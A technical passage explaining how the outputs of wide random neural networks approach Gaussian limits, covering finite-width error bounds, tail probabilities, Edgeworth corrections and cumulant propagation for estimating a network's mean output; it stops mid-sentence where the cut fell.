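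Goldt and colleagues replace the neurons one at a time by Gaussian variables c_1 w_i·x + noise, where the noise is independent between neurons. To separate neuron i from the others, they write every other pre-activation j as ρ_ij times pre-activation i, plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with pre-activation i, and therefore independent of it, because the two are jointly Gaussian. Replacing neuron i therefore affects the rest of the sum only through the numbers ρ_ij. This step requires Gaussian pre-activations, so it does not directly apply to other inputs.

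The last term of the bound limits the number of strongly correlated neurons. A group of g identical neurons adds g(g − 1) to the sum of ρ_ij⁴, and this sum must be much smaller than √p for the bound to be small. So g must be much smaller than p^(1/4), which is 10 at a width of 10,000. The true limit is higher. If the neurons are bounded, the group contributes at most about g/√p to the output, which is negligible when g is much smaller than √p, or 100 at the same width.

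The bound also fails if many small groups are spread over the whole network. Duplicating every neuron makes the sum of ρ_ij⁴ at least p, so the last term grows like √p. But the duplicated network computes the same function as a network of half the width with output weights √2 times as large, so its output is Gaussian in the limit if the smaller network's output is. The theorem is therefore most useful when a few neurons are strongly correlated and the others are nearly orthogonal.

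The coefficient c_2 matters because it multiplies the part of M₂ that does not shrink. For random hidden weights in the proportional regime, the entries of R̃ ∘ R̃ are all positive and average 1/d. They add up along the direction where all output weights are equal, and the second term of the bound is roughly |c_2| (p/d) |ā|, where ā is the average output weight. This term is zero for odd activation functions and of order 1/√p for output weights with independent random signs. Goldt and colleagues show that the whole bound is then of order 1/√p with high probability. For ReLU neurons with equal output weights, the bound does not go to zero.

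### When the bound does not vanish

An upper bound that stays above zero does not prove that the output is non-Gaussian. As a test case, take the even activation function σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, for which c_2 = 1 and all other coefficients are zero. Let all output weights equal 1, and let p = d = 10,000. The output then has only a quadratic part, so the criterion for the eigenvalues of B determines whether it is Gaussian.

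For random hidden weights, the second term of the bound is about 1. The eigenvalues of Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ lie between 0 and about 4, and the sum of their squares is about 2p. This gives

r ≈ 4/√(2p) ≈ 0.03,

so the output is close to Gaussian and becomes exactly Gaussian in the limit. Its excess kurtosis is about 42/d, or 0.004. Its skewness, the third cumulant divided by the cubed standard deviation, is about 0.05.

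The bound fails here because the Gaussian variables that the proof uses as replacements have independent noise terms, so their scaled sum has variance 1. The true variance, calculated earlier for this activation function, is 1 + p/d = 2. The proof therefore bounds the distance from the true output to a Gaussian with the wrong variance, and that distance is at least half the difference between the variances.

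Now choose hidden weights that all lean slightly towards one direction. Let the input have one extra entry x_0, and let the pre-activation of neuron i be 0.1 x_0 + √0.99 x_i. Every correlation ρ_ij is then 0.01, so the covariance between any two activations is 0.0001, the same as the average for random weights. The variance of the output is again 2, and the second term of the bound is again about 1. But the small contributions of x_0 add up, and the output is approximately

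(x_0² − 1)/√2 + G,

where G is an independent, approximately standard Gaussian. Half of the variance comes from a single chi-squared term, r is about 0.7, and the excess kurtosis is about 3. If the correlations shrink like 1/√p as the width grows, this shape persists in the limit.

The correlations have a magnitude of around 0.01 in both networks, so this cannot explain the difference between them. With random weights, however, the correlations have mixed signs and the variance is spread over thousands of directions in the input space.

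### What holds for most output weights

An older line of work needs neither Gaussian inputs nor nearly orthogonal weights. Vladimir Sudakov in 1978 and Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in 1984 studied low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data, and found that most of them are nearly Gaussian. A network's output is such a projection of its p activations. Let h be the vector of centred activations for a random input, and draw the output weights a_i as independent standard Gaussians, without reference to the inputs. Goldt and colleagues give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the centred output a·h/√p to be nearly Gaussian for most draws of a. They amount to the following:

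1. |h|²/p is close to its mean for most inputs.
2. The sum of all squared entries of the covariance matrix of h is much smaller than p².

A comparison of two inputs shows why they suffice.

1. For a fixed input, the output is exactly Gaussian over draws of a, with variance |h|²/p. By the first condition, this variance is nearly the same for most inputs.
2. For two independent inputs with activation vectors h and h′, the outputs are jointly Gaussian over draws of a, with covariance h·h′/p. The mean square of this covariance is the sum in the second condition divided by p². The outputs are therefore nearly independent for most pairs of inputs.
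3. Take any bounded, smooth test function of the output and average it over inputs. The variance of this average over draws of a is the covariance between the test function's values at two independent inputs, which is nearly zero. Almost every draw of a therefore gives nearly the same average, the one for the Gaussian in step 1.

The argument derives a statement about case (b) from the easier case (a). It only requires typical covariances between neurons to tend to zero, however slowly. By contrast, if the output weights are all equal and the covariances are too, the covariances must be much smaller than 1/p.

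The parity neurons satisfy both conditions, since |h|²/p is always 1 and the sum in the second condition is p. With m = 10 and random output weights, the output over the 1,024 possible inputs is therefore close to Gaussian, whereas it is almost constant with equal output weights. The common-scale neurons violate the first condition, and the common-factor neurons violate the second, so their outputs are not Gaussian even for typical random output weights.

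A statement about most random choices of output weights does not cover a particular vector such as (1, 1, …, 1), or output weights fitted to data by training. Goldt and colleagues therefore describe the exceptions directly. The output weights must avoid the directions in which M₁ and M₂ have eigenvalues that do not go to zero. For random hidden weights in the proportional regime, the only such direction is the one in which all output weights are equal, and even there the output can be Gaussian, as the example above shows.

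In that regime, the quadratic part is safe for every bounded choice of output weights, including trained ones, provided that the input is new. If no output weight exceeds A in size and their mean square is 1, then r is at most about

A (1 + √(p/d))² / √p.

With output weights of ±1 and p = d = 10,000, the upper bound on r is 0.04, so the excess kurtosis of the quadratic part is at most about 0.02. When p is much larger than d, the bound is roughly A√p/d, which does not go to zero if the width p grows like d².

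At such widths there are enough neurons to build almost any quadratic function, since a quadratic form in d variables has only d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. Setting a_i = H_2(√d u·w_i) singles out one direction u by giving neurons aligned with u larger output weights. The resulting chi-squared term in u·x accounts for about 2p/(d² + 2p) of the quadratic part's variance. At a width of p = 10,000, this share is 0.02% if d = 10,000 but two thirds if d = 100. With d = 100, the excess kurtosis of the quadratic part is about 5.3, compared with 0.24 for output weights with random signs.

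Training can also produce such output weights. Wen and colleagues trained the output weights of a network with random hidden weights, p = 1,250, d = 50 and σ(z) = z² on 2,500 examples. The outputs on new inputs were approximately Gaussian when the labels were a random polynomial of the input, but clearly non-Gaussian when the labels depended on a single direction in the input space.

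## How large the error is at a finite width

The Gaussian limit is useful in practice only if networks of realistic width are already close to it. Mathematicians have proved many bounds on the remaining error for untrained networks. Some are informative at a width of a few thousand, and others only at impractically large widths. This section deals with case (a), in which the inputs are fixed and the weights are random and independent. The output weights have mean zero.

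### The excess kurtosis of a single output

For a single input, the excess kurtosis has an exact formula at every width. Write h = σ(w·x) for the activation of one neuron. Each of the p independent terms a_i h_i has variance E[a²]E[h²] and fourth cumulant E[a⁴]E[h⁴] − 3(E[a²]E[h²])². Their scaled sum has the same variance and 1/p times the fourth cumulant, so its excess kurtosis is

(1/p) ( E[a⁴]E[h⁴] / (E[a²]E[h²])² − 3 ).

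For standard Gaussian pre-activations this gives:

| Activation function | Output weights ±1 at random | Gaussian output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −2/p | 0 |
| erf(z/√2) | −1.2/p | 2.4/p |
| ReLU | 3/p | 15/p |

With sign neurons and random signs as output weights, all four moments equal 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2/p, as for coin tosses. If the output weights are Gaussian instead, E[a⁴]/(E[a²])² is 3 and the excess kurtosis is zero, because the output is exactly Gaussian at every width.

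A ReLU neuron has E[h²] = 1/2 and E[h⁴] = 3/2, half the moments of a standard Gaussian, because it is zero half of the time. The ratio E[h⁴]/(E[h²])² is therefore 6, and with Gaussian output weights each neuron's contribution to the sum has an excess kurtosis of 3 × 6 − 3 = 15. The excess kurtosis of the sum is 15 divided by the width, which is 0.15 at a width of 100 and 0.0015 at a width of 10,000.

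### Distances and the Berry–Esseen theorem

A small excess kurtosis does not by itself guarantee that probabilities are accurate. Error bounds therefore use distances between whole distributions:

- The Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds t, between the probabilities that the two variables are at most t.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event at all.
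- The convex distance applies to several outputs at once and considers only events that are convex sets.
- The Wasserstein distance, as before, is the least average distance that probability must be moved. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses the root mean square instead and is never smaller.

For a single output, the Kolmogorov distance is at most the convex distance, which is at most the total variation distance. Rescaling the outputs does not change any of these three distances, but a Wasserstein distance has the same units as the output.

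The measured error depends on the choice of distance, even when the output is a sum of coin tosses, as it is with sign neurons and random signs as output weights. This output takes only p + 1 different values. A Gaussian variable takes one of these values with probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1 at every width. At p = 100, the output is exactly zero with probability 8%, so its distribution function jumps by 0.08 there. The Gaussian distribution function is continuous, and the Kolmogorov distance is half the jump, or 0.04. In general, the Kolmogorov distance is about 0.4/√p and the Wasserstein distance is about 0.5/√p. Both shrink much more slowly than the excess kurtosis, which is −2/p.

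Coin tosses are close to the worst case. Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved independently in the early 1940s that, for independent and identically distributed terms X_i with mean zero and variance v, the Kolmogorov distance between the scaled sum and its Gaussian limit is at most

C E|X|³ / (v^(3/2) √p).

Irina Shevtsova showed in 2011 that the Berry–Esseen bound holds with C = 0.4748. For 100 coin tosses the bound is then 0.047, close to the true distance of 0.040. For ReLU neurons with Gaussian output weights, the bound is 1.71/√p, which is 0.17 at p = 100, while the true distance is about 0.003.

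The Berry–Esseen bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√p in general, because it uses only the second and third moments and so also applies to discrete and skewed terms. Skewness also produces an error of order 1/√p. Suppose the output weights have mean zero, taking the value 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. With ReLU neurons, the output then has a skewness of 1.6/√p and a Kolmogorov distance from a Gaussian of about 0.11/√p.

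### Why Gaussian output weights give a faster rate

Gaussian output weights remove both the discreteness and the skewness. As shown earlier, the output is then exactly Gaussian for fixed hidden weights, with variance Q = (1/p) Σ_i σ(w_i·x)². The average of a test function over the output weights is therefore some function G(Q). If v is the mean of Q, then averaging over the hidden weights gives

E[G(Q)] ≈ G(v) + G′(v) E[Q − v] + ½ G″(v) E[(Q − v)²].

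The middle term is zero. Q typically differs from v by an amount of order 1/√p, but only the square of this difference contributes to the error, so the error is of order 1/p. Starting from the average of |Q − v| ignores the cancellation and gives an estimate of order 1/√p.

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a bound by applying Stein's method twice. After rescaling the output f to variance 1, so that Q has mean 1, the proof has three steps:

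1. Stein's method shows that the total variation distance is at most twice the average size of E[1 − Q | f], the mean of 1 − Q among networks with the same output f.
2. This average size is the largest value of E[g(f)(1 − Q)] over functions g that stay between −1 and 1.
3. Solving Stein's equation for g gives a function u with |u′| ≤ 4, and E[g(f)(1 − Q)] equals E[u′(f)(1 − Q)²], which is at most 4 Var(Q).

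The total variation distance is therefore at most 8 Var(Q). Since the excess kurtosis of the output is 3 Var(Q), the bound is 8/3 times the excess kurtosis. A similar argument bounds the Wasserstein distance by 4/3 times the excess kurtosis, in standard deviations of the output. Neither bound has an unknown constant. For ReLU neurons they are 40/p and 20/p:

| Distance | Upper bound | p = 100 | p = 1,000 | p = 10,000 | Approximate true value |
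|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov (Berry–Esseen) | 1.71/√p | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.34/p |
| Total variation | 40/p | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.87/p |
| Wasserstein | 20/p | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.94/p |

The last column uses the leading correction to the Gaussian, which is proportional to the excess kurtosis. The total variation bound, 40/p, is about 46 times too large, but at a width of 10,000 it guarantees that no probability is off by more than 0.4 percentage points. This is an absolute error, so the guarantee is of little use for events with probability below 0.4%. The bound also applies to the Kolmogorov distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance, and it is tighter than the Berry–Esseen bound above a width of about 550.

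Favaro and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/p, by comparing the average of cos(f) for the network with its average for the Gaussian. For fixed hidden weights, the network's average is exp(−Q/2), and averaging over Q raises it by about exp(−1/2) Var(Q)/8. The total variation distance for ReLU neurons is therefore at least about 0.19/p. For sign neurons, Q is constant, so the upper and lower bounds are both zero. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a continuous activation function.

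### Several inputs

The double use of Stein's method does not extend to the joint distribution of the outputs at several inputs, and Favaro and colleagues obtain only a bound of order 1/√p on the convex distance. For two orthogonal unit-length inputs, with ReLU neurons and standard Gaussian hidden weights, the bound is about 13,600/√p. The convex distance is never more than 1, so the bound is uninformative below a width of about 180 million.

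Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, recover the rate 1/p for any fixed number of inputs, in both the total variation and the 2-Wasserstein distance. They bound the relative entropy, which measures how far one probability density is from another. It is roughly quadratic in small differences, so differences of order 1/p in the density give a relative entropy of order 1/p². The total variation distance and the 2-Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian are each at most a constant times the square root of the relative entropy, which gives the rate 1/p. Dario Trevisan had already proved this rate for Wasserstein distances in 2023. The rate is the best possible, because the distance for several inputs is at least as large as the distance for one of them.

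This result requires the matrix K of kernel values at the inputs to be invertible. For a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, K is invertible if the network has biases and the inputs are distinct, or if it has no biases and no input is a multiple of another. If K is singular, the best known rate for the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1/√p.

Celli and Peccati also bound the error in Bayesian predictions, again at the rate 1/p, but the constant can be very large. It contains roughly the square of the ratio between the largest possible likelihood of the labels and their average likelihood under the prior. Suppose the outputs at the training inputs are nearly independent with variance 1, and the label noise has standard deviation 0.1. Each label then multiplies the ratio by at least 10, so with ten labels the squared ratio is at least 10^20. Matthews and colleagues observed far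 closer agreement at a width of 50 than this bound could guarantee.

### The number of inputs

Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examine how the error depends on the number n of inputs. They start from a bound by Andrea Basteri and Dario Trevisan, whose proof is short for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights:

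1. For fixed hidden weights, the n outputs are jointly Gaussian with a random covariance matrix K̂, whose average is K.
2. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two centred Gaussians is at most the Frobenius norm of √K̂ − √K, the difference between the square roots of their covariance matrices.
3. This norm is at most that of K̂ − K divided by √λ, where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of K.
4. K̂ is an average of p independent matrices, so the mean square of the norm of K̂ − K is proportional to 1/p.

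Together these steps bound the 2-Wasserstein distance by

√( Σ_{j,k} Var(σ_j σ_k) / (λ p) ),

where σ_j is the activation of one neuron at input j. The rate is only 1/√p because the proof compares each draw of the hidden weights with the limit separately, and so misses the cancellation described above. On the other hand, the constant is easy to compute and often small. For one input and ReLU neurons, the bound is √(5/p) standard deviations, or 0.022 at a width of 10,000. For the two inputs at right angles it is 2.9/√p, or 0.029 at the same width, compared with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each output.

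With n inputs, the sum under the root has n² terms, so its square root grows at most in proportion to n. Wiederhold and colleagues assume that λ also grows in proportion to n, which they call an effective-rank condition. The bound is then of order √(n/p), so it is small only when the width is much larger than the number of inputs.

Part of this growth occurs only because the distance adds up errors across the outputs. If each of n outputs is off by 0.01, the vector of outputs is off by 0.01√n. Wiederhold and colleagues therefore divide the distance by √n to get a root-mean-square error per input. Under the effective-rank condition, the bound on this error is a constant times 1/√p, however many inputs there are.

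The condition holds for polynomial activation functions on regular grids of inputs. With σ(z) = z², for example, the function depends on at most d(d + 1)/2 numbers. Inputs beyond that number only add variance to the same directions, so the positive eigenvalues of K grow with n.

ReLU networks have no such limit, and K can stay invertible for any number of inputs. If n inputs have length one and are all at right angles to one another, which requires d ≥ n, the smallest eigenvalue of K is 0.34 for every n, and the bound per input is about 0.81√(n/p) for large n. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, that is 0.26, more than a third of the output's standard deviation. So for ReLU neurons, this bound can still grow with the number of inputs when the error is measured per input.

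### When the kernel is nearly singular

The eigenvalue λ is in the denominator, so the bound grows without limit as two inputs approach each other. For ReLU neurons and two inputs one degree apart, λ is about 0.00008 and the bound is 256/√p. At a width of 10,000, the bound is 2.6, which is several times the standard deviation of either output.

In this case the bound is far too large. The outputs at the two inputs differ by only about 0.012, both in the network and in the Gaussian limit. We can therefore use the one-input bound for the error at the first input and add these small differences to bound the error at the second. The resulting bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance is about 0.04.

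Under the convex and total variation distances, the error can be large when two inputs are nearly identical. With Gaussian output weights and sign neurons, each output is exactly Gaussian on its own. A neuron gives different activations for two inputs one degree apart only if its dividing plane falls between them, which happens with probability 1/180. At a width of 100, 57% of networks have no such neuron, so their two outputs are equal. In a jointly Gaussian pair with the same covariance, the two values would be equal with probability zero. The pairs of equal outputs form a line, which is a convex set, so the convex distance is at least 0.57.

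The difference between the two outputs has an excess kurtosis of 537/p, by the same calculation as for a single output. At a width of 1,000 this is 0.54, because only five or six neurons typically contribute to the difference. With ReLU, all active neurons contribute, and the excess kurtosis of the difference is about 15/p, the same as for each output.

### The network as a whole function

Bounding the largest error over a whole region of inputs requires comparing the network and the Gaussian process as random functions. Early bounds of this kind were very weak for ReLU. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm, 2021) proves a bound that shrinks roughly like 1/log p when the inputs lie on a sphere and the output weights are random signs. In 100 input dimensions, this bound would require about 10^30 neurons to guarantee an error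 of 0.1, even ignoring an unspecified constant.

Cammarota, Marinucci and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Functional Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain a similar logarithmic rate for Gaussian output weights by splitting the Hermite expansion of σ at some degree k. The approximation error of the lower part grows roughly like a power of 3^k, so k can be at most of order log p. They count all of the higher part as error. For ReLU, the standard deviation of this part falls only like k^(−3/4), because ReLU has a kink, and the resulting rate is (log p)^(−3/4). Smoother functions have smaller high-degree coefficients, so their rates are better.

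Later proofs avoid this expansion. The table gives the main rates for networks with one hidden layer, mostly as Wiederhold and colleagues collect them:

| Inputs | Distance | Activation function | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Total variation, Wasserstein | Continuous, including ReLU | p^(−1) |
| Finite set, K invertible | Total variation, 2-Wasserstein | Smooth or piecewise linear | p^(−1) |
| Finite set, any K | 2-Wasserstein | Bounded slope | p^(−1/2) |
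| Sphere | 2-Wasserstein, mean-square error over inputs | ReLU | p^(−1/8) |
| Ball | 2-Wasserstein, largest error over inputs | Smooth | p^(−1/8) |
| Any closed and bounded set | 2-Wasserstein, largest error over inputs | Polynomial | p^(−1/2) |

Halving a bound requires twice as many neurons if it shrinks as p^(−1), four times as many for p^(−1/2), and 256 times as many for p^(−1/8).

The last row gives the main theorem of Wiederhold and colleagues. They apply the bound per input to finer and finer grids, which works because its constant does not grow with the number of grid points. For a polynomial of degree r, they then bound the largest error by the mean-square error times (r + 1)^d. This factor is 59,049 for a quadratic activation function (r = 2) in ten input dimensions (d = 10), so the constant, though explicit, is of little practical use.

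Some dependence on the input dimension d is unavoidable. For σ(z) = z² and random signs as output weights, Eldan and colleagues point out that the network as a whole is far from any Gaussian process when the width p is much smaller than d³. With 100 input dimensions, the width therefore has to be around a million or more. A much narrower network can still be almost perfectly Gaussian at each input, since the output at a single input on the unit sphere has an excess kurtosis of 8.7/p in any dimension, which is less than 0.001 at a width of 10,000.

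### Non-Gaussian weights and more layers

Most of these bounds assume Gaussian weights. Celli allows any weight distribution with mean zero and enough finite moments (20 for a single input and one hidden layer), provided that the network has Gaussian biases and σ has bounded slope. The error is then of order 1/√p in the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances. For several inputs, the same rate holds in the convex distance under further conditions on σ and K. The example with skewed output weights shows that this rate cannot be improved without further assumptions about the weights. The constant is explicit, but its first factor alone is about 7 million for one hidden layer, so the bound is uninformative at realistic widths.

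The same constant explains why Celli's theorem for growing depth allows only about (log p)^(1/3) layers. With L hidden layers, the constant grows roughly like 2^(cL³) for some fixed c > 0. The bound goes to zero only if this constant stays well below √p, so L³ can be at most of order log p. Even if c were 1, a width of one million would allow fewer than three layers.

ReLU networks tolerate much more depth than this. In a network with Gaussian weights, no biases and L hidden layers of width p, each layer multiplies the conditional variance of the output by an independent random factor. The excess kurtosis at a single input is therefore exactly

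3 [ (1 + 5/p)^L − 1 ],

which is close to 15L/p when L is much smaller than p. The inequality of Favaro and colleagues applies at any depth, so the total variation distance is at most about 40L/p. Depth therefore only has to be small compared with width. At a width of 100, going from one hidden layer to ten raises the excess kurtosis from 0.15 to 1.9, while ten layers of width 1,000 bring it back to 0.15.

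## Rare values and corrections to the Gaussian

The bounds in the previous section limit the absolute error, but for rare outputs the relevant quantity is the ratio of the true probability to the Gaussian one. This ratio can be far from 1 even when a histogram of the outputs looks Gaussian.

If |σ| ≤ B and |a_i| ≤ A, the output cannot exceed AB√p, whereas a Gaussian variable has no upper limit. For example, the output of p = 100 sign neurons with random hidden weights, a fixed input and output weights of 1 is the sum of 100 independent random signs divided by 10. Its largest possible value is 10, which requires all signs to be +1 and has probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). A standard Gaussian is 10 or more with probability about 8 × 10^(−24), which is about ten million times as high.

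| Output at least | 100 random signs | Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10^(−5) | 3.2 × 10^(−5) | 1.24 |
| 6 | 5.6 × 10^(−10) | 9.9 × 10^(−10) | 0.57 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^(−17) | 6.2 × 10^(−16) | 0.025 |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10^(−31) | 7.6 × 10^(−24) | 0.0000001 |

The first two ratios are above 1 because the possible outputs are 0.2 apart and each threshold is a possible output. The Kolmogorov distance, 0.04, is the error in the middle of the distribution, and it would be the same if the Gaussian fit the tails much worse.

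### How far the Gaussian tail can be trusted

Harald Cramér worked on insurance, where the probability of very large total claims matters. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, studied p independent, identically distributed terms with mean zero, assuming that the average of exp(hX) is finite for all small h. Bounded neurons always satisfy this assumption. The probability that the sum exceeds x standard deviations, divided by the Gaussian probability, is then approximately

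exp( (x³/√p) λ(x/√p) ),

as long as x is much smaller than √p/log p. Here λ is a power series whose coefficients depend on the cumulants of a single term. If each term has skewness s and excess kurtosis k, the exponent begins

s x³/(6√p) + (k − 3s²) x⁴/(24p).

For skewed terms, the relative error therefore vanishes only if x is much smaller than p^(1/6), which is 4.6 at a width of 10,000. Symmetric terms have s = 0, so x only has to be much smaller than p^(1/4), which is 10 at the same width. Probabilists use the term "moderate deviations" for values between ordinary fluctuations and those of order √p.

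The size of the discrepancy also depends on the constants s and k. The ReLU network with skewed output weights from the previous section has s = 1.6. At a width of 10,000, its output exceeds four standard deviations about 19% more often than a Gaussian would, and five standard deviations about 39% more often. For random signs, k = −2, and the ratio of the tail probability to the Gaussian's is roughly exp(−x⁴/(12p)). This ratio falls to one half near x = 5.4 at p = 100, but only near x = 17 at p = 10,000. A Gaussian exceeds 17 standard deviations with probability 4 × 10^(−65), so the discrepancy has no practical importance at that width.

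Terms with heavier tails can violate Cramér's assumption. One remedy is to divide the sum by the square root of the sum of its squared terms, instead of by a fixed standard deviation. Qi-Man Shao showed in 1999 that a finite third moment is then enough for the ratio of the tail probability beyond x to its Gaussian value to approach 1, for x much smaller than p^(1/6). *Sharp Cramér-type moderate deviation bounds for the self-normalized maximum of partial sums* (2026) recounts this result. For random signs the two divisors are the same, because the squares add up to p.

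### Tail bounds without a Gaussian limit

Boundedness and independence give upper bounds on rare probabilities at every width, without any limit theorem. For random signs the argument has three steps:

1. For any s > 0, the probability that f ≥ x is at most exp(−sx) times the average of exp(sf), by Markov's inequality.
2. The signs are independent, so this average is cosh(s/√p)^p, which is at most exp(s²/2).
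3. Choosing s = x gives the bound exp(−x²/2).

At p = 100 and x = 10, the bound is 2 × 10^(−22). Minimising over s without the simplification in step 2 gives 2^(−100), the exact probability. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 extends step 3 to independent contributions with mean zero and size at most AB, giving the bound exp(−x²/(2A²B²)). This bound can be loose because it uses the largest possible contribution instead of the standard deviation. For erf(z/√2) neurons with random signs as output weights, the bound on the probability of exceeding three standard deviations is 22%, while the Gaussian probability is 0.13%.

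Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2013), in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables*, prove a sharper result for weighted sums of independent random signs. If the squared weights add up to at most 1, the probability that the sum is at least x is at most 3.178 times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at least x, for any x and any number of terms. Two equally weighted signs attain this factor at x = √2. The bound also covers sums dominated by one term, which are not close to Gaussian.

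This result also gives a bound for correlated neurons when the output weights are independent random signs and the activations are at most B in absolute value. For any fixed activations, the output is a weighted sum of random signs, so the probability that it reaches x is at most 3.178 times the probability that a standard Gaussian reaches x/B, however strongly the neurons depend on one another. If the output weights are fixed, bounded activations alone don't guarantee this bound. With all output weights equal to 1, the 1,023 parity neurons produce an output of about 32 for one input in 1,024, while a standard Gaussian reaches that value with probability about 10^(−224).

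When the weights are fixed and the input is Gaussian, a limit on the slope of f can replace boundedness. If f never changes by more than S times the distance between two inputs, the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2S²)). For random hidden weight vectors of length one with p = d, output weights with mean square 1 and an activation function with slope at most 1, S is at most about 2. This bound holds for ReLU neurons and for any output weights with that mean square, including trained ones.

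### Correcting the Gaussian with cumulants

Upper bounds do not estimate how likely a rare output is. The Edgeworth series does, by multiplying the Gaussian density by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the higher cumulants. For an output scaled to variance 1, with no skewness and excess kurtosis κ, the density with the first correction is

φ(z) [1 + (κ/24)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)],

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The polynomial is a Hermite polynomial, so it averages to zero under the Gaussian and leaves the total probability and the variance unchanged. It changes the fourth moment from 3 to 3 + κ. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) uses this kind of correction to build a non-Gaussian prior for networks of finite width.

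According to *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020), the odd cumulants of a random network's outputs vanish, and the cumulant of order 2r is of order p^(1−r). The fourth cumulant therefore gives a correction of order 1/p, and the sixth gives one of order 1/p². (If the output weights are skewed, as in the example above, a term of order 1/√p comes first.)

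Integrating the corrected density from t upwards gives the tail probability

P(Z ≥ t) + (κ/24)(t³ − 3t) φ(t),

where Z is a standard Gaussian. At a width of 100, ReLU neurons with Gaussian output weights have κ = 0.15, by the kurtosis formula of the previous section. This gives:

| Standard deviations | Gaussian | With first correction | True value, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00185 | 0.00183 |
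| 5 | 2.9 × 10^(−7) | 1.3 × 10^(−6) | 2.4 × 10^(−6) |

At three standard deviations, the correction removes almost all of the error. At five, the correction is 3.6 times as large as the Gaussian probability, and the corrected probability is still too low by almost half. Further out, the corrected density can become negative. For 100 erf(z/√2) neurons with random signs as output weights, κ is −0.012 and the corrected density is negative beyond 6.9 standard deviations.

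*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026) proves bounds with optimal rates on the total variation distance between a network's outputs and their truncated Edgeworth expansion. It also bounds the error from using the expansion as a prior in Bayesian inference. Both results again bound absolute errors.

### The mean output of one particular network

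These Edgeworth corrections describe an average over random weights. A different problem is to calculate the average output of one network with known weights over random inputs. The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the output divided by √N.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate this average from the network's weights, without running it on any input. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are fully connected networks.) They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to detect rare, dangerous behaviour that sampling might never reveal. Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

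With one hidden layer and standard Gaussian inputs, it works as follows:

1. The input has mean zero, the identity matrix as its covariance matrix, and no higher cumulants.
2. Each pre-activation w_i·x is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance |w_i|².
3. The mean activation of neuron i is an integral over one Gaussian variable. For ReLU it equals |w_i|/√(2π).
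4. The mean output is the sum of these means, weighted by the output weights and divided by √p. For ReLU this is (1/√(2πp)) Σ_i a_i |w_i|.

The calculated mean is exact at any width, even if the neurons are correlated, because the mean of a sum depends only on the mean of each term. Computing it takes about as much work as running the network once, whereas sampling needs 10,000 runs to reduce the error to 1% of the output's standard deviation.

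### From one hidden layer to several

The pre-activations in a second hidden layer are weighted sums of ReLU outputs. By the central limit theorem, they should be nearly Gaussian, but they are not exactly Gaussian, and their variances depend on the covariances in the first layer.

The simplest method that tracks these covariances is covariance propagation. It repeats four steps at every hidden layer:

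1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix, and multiply the covariance matrix by the weight matrix on one side and its transpose on the other. This gives the exact means and covariances of the pre-activations if those of the previous layer were exact.
2. Treat the pre-activations as jointly Gaussian with these means and covariances.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each activation from integrals over one variable.
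4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance of their pre-activations by the average slope of the activation function at each neuron.

Multiplying the last hidden layer's mean activations by the output weights gives the estimate. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has mean m and standard deviation s, the mean activation in step 3 is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), and the average slope in step 4 is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

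Step 4 keeps only the linear term of the Hermite expansion of the covariance. Wright, Nakahira and Moura had already derived a formula for the whole covariance in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024). Wu and colleagues find that the omitted terms matter little in wide networks with random weights.

The main error comes from step 2. To reduce it, the general algorithm tracks mixed cumulants up to a chosen order K and uses them to correct the Gaussian approximation in each layer. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2. The case K = 1 tracks only the means and the average variance of the activations.

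### Why repeated neurons need special care

A mixed cumulant can contain the same neuron more than once. For instance, a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself. Applying step 4 to variances as well would cause a large error at every width.

For a ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian pre-activation, the average slope is 1/2, so step 4 would give a variance of 1/4. The true variance is about 0.34, of which the linear term accounts for only 73%. The higher terms account for the rest. They are negligible in the covariance of two different neurons in a wide network, where they contain higher powers of a small correlation, but not in the variance of a single neuron, whose correlation with itself is always 1.

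The error would also carry over to the next layer. The variance of a pre-activation there includes a sum of p variances, each multiplied by a squared weight of order 1/p, so a 27% error in all of them does not average out.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function. The variance is the mean of σ² minus the squared mean of σ, and for a Gaussian pre-activation both are integrals over one variable. At third order, if h_i is the activation of neuron i, they use the identity

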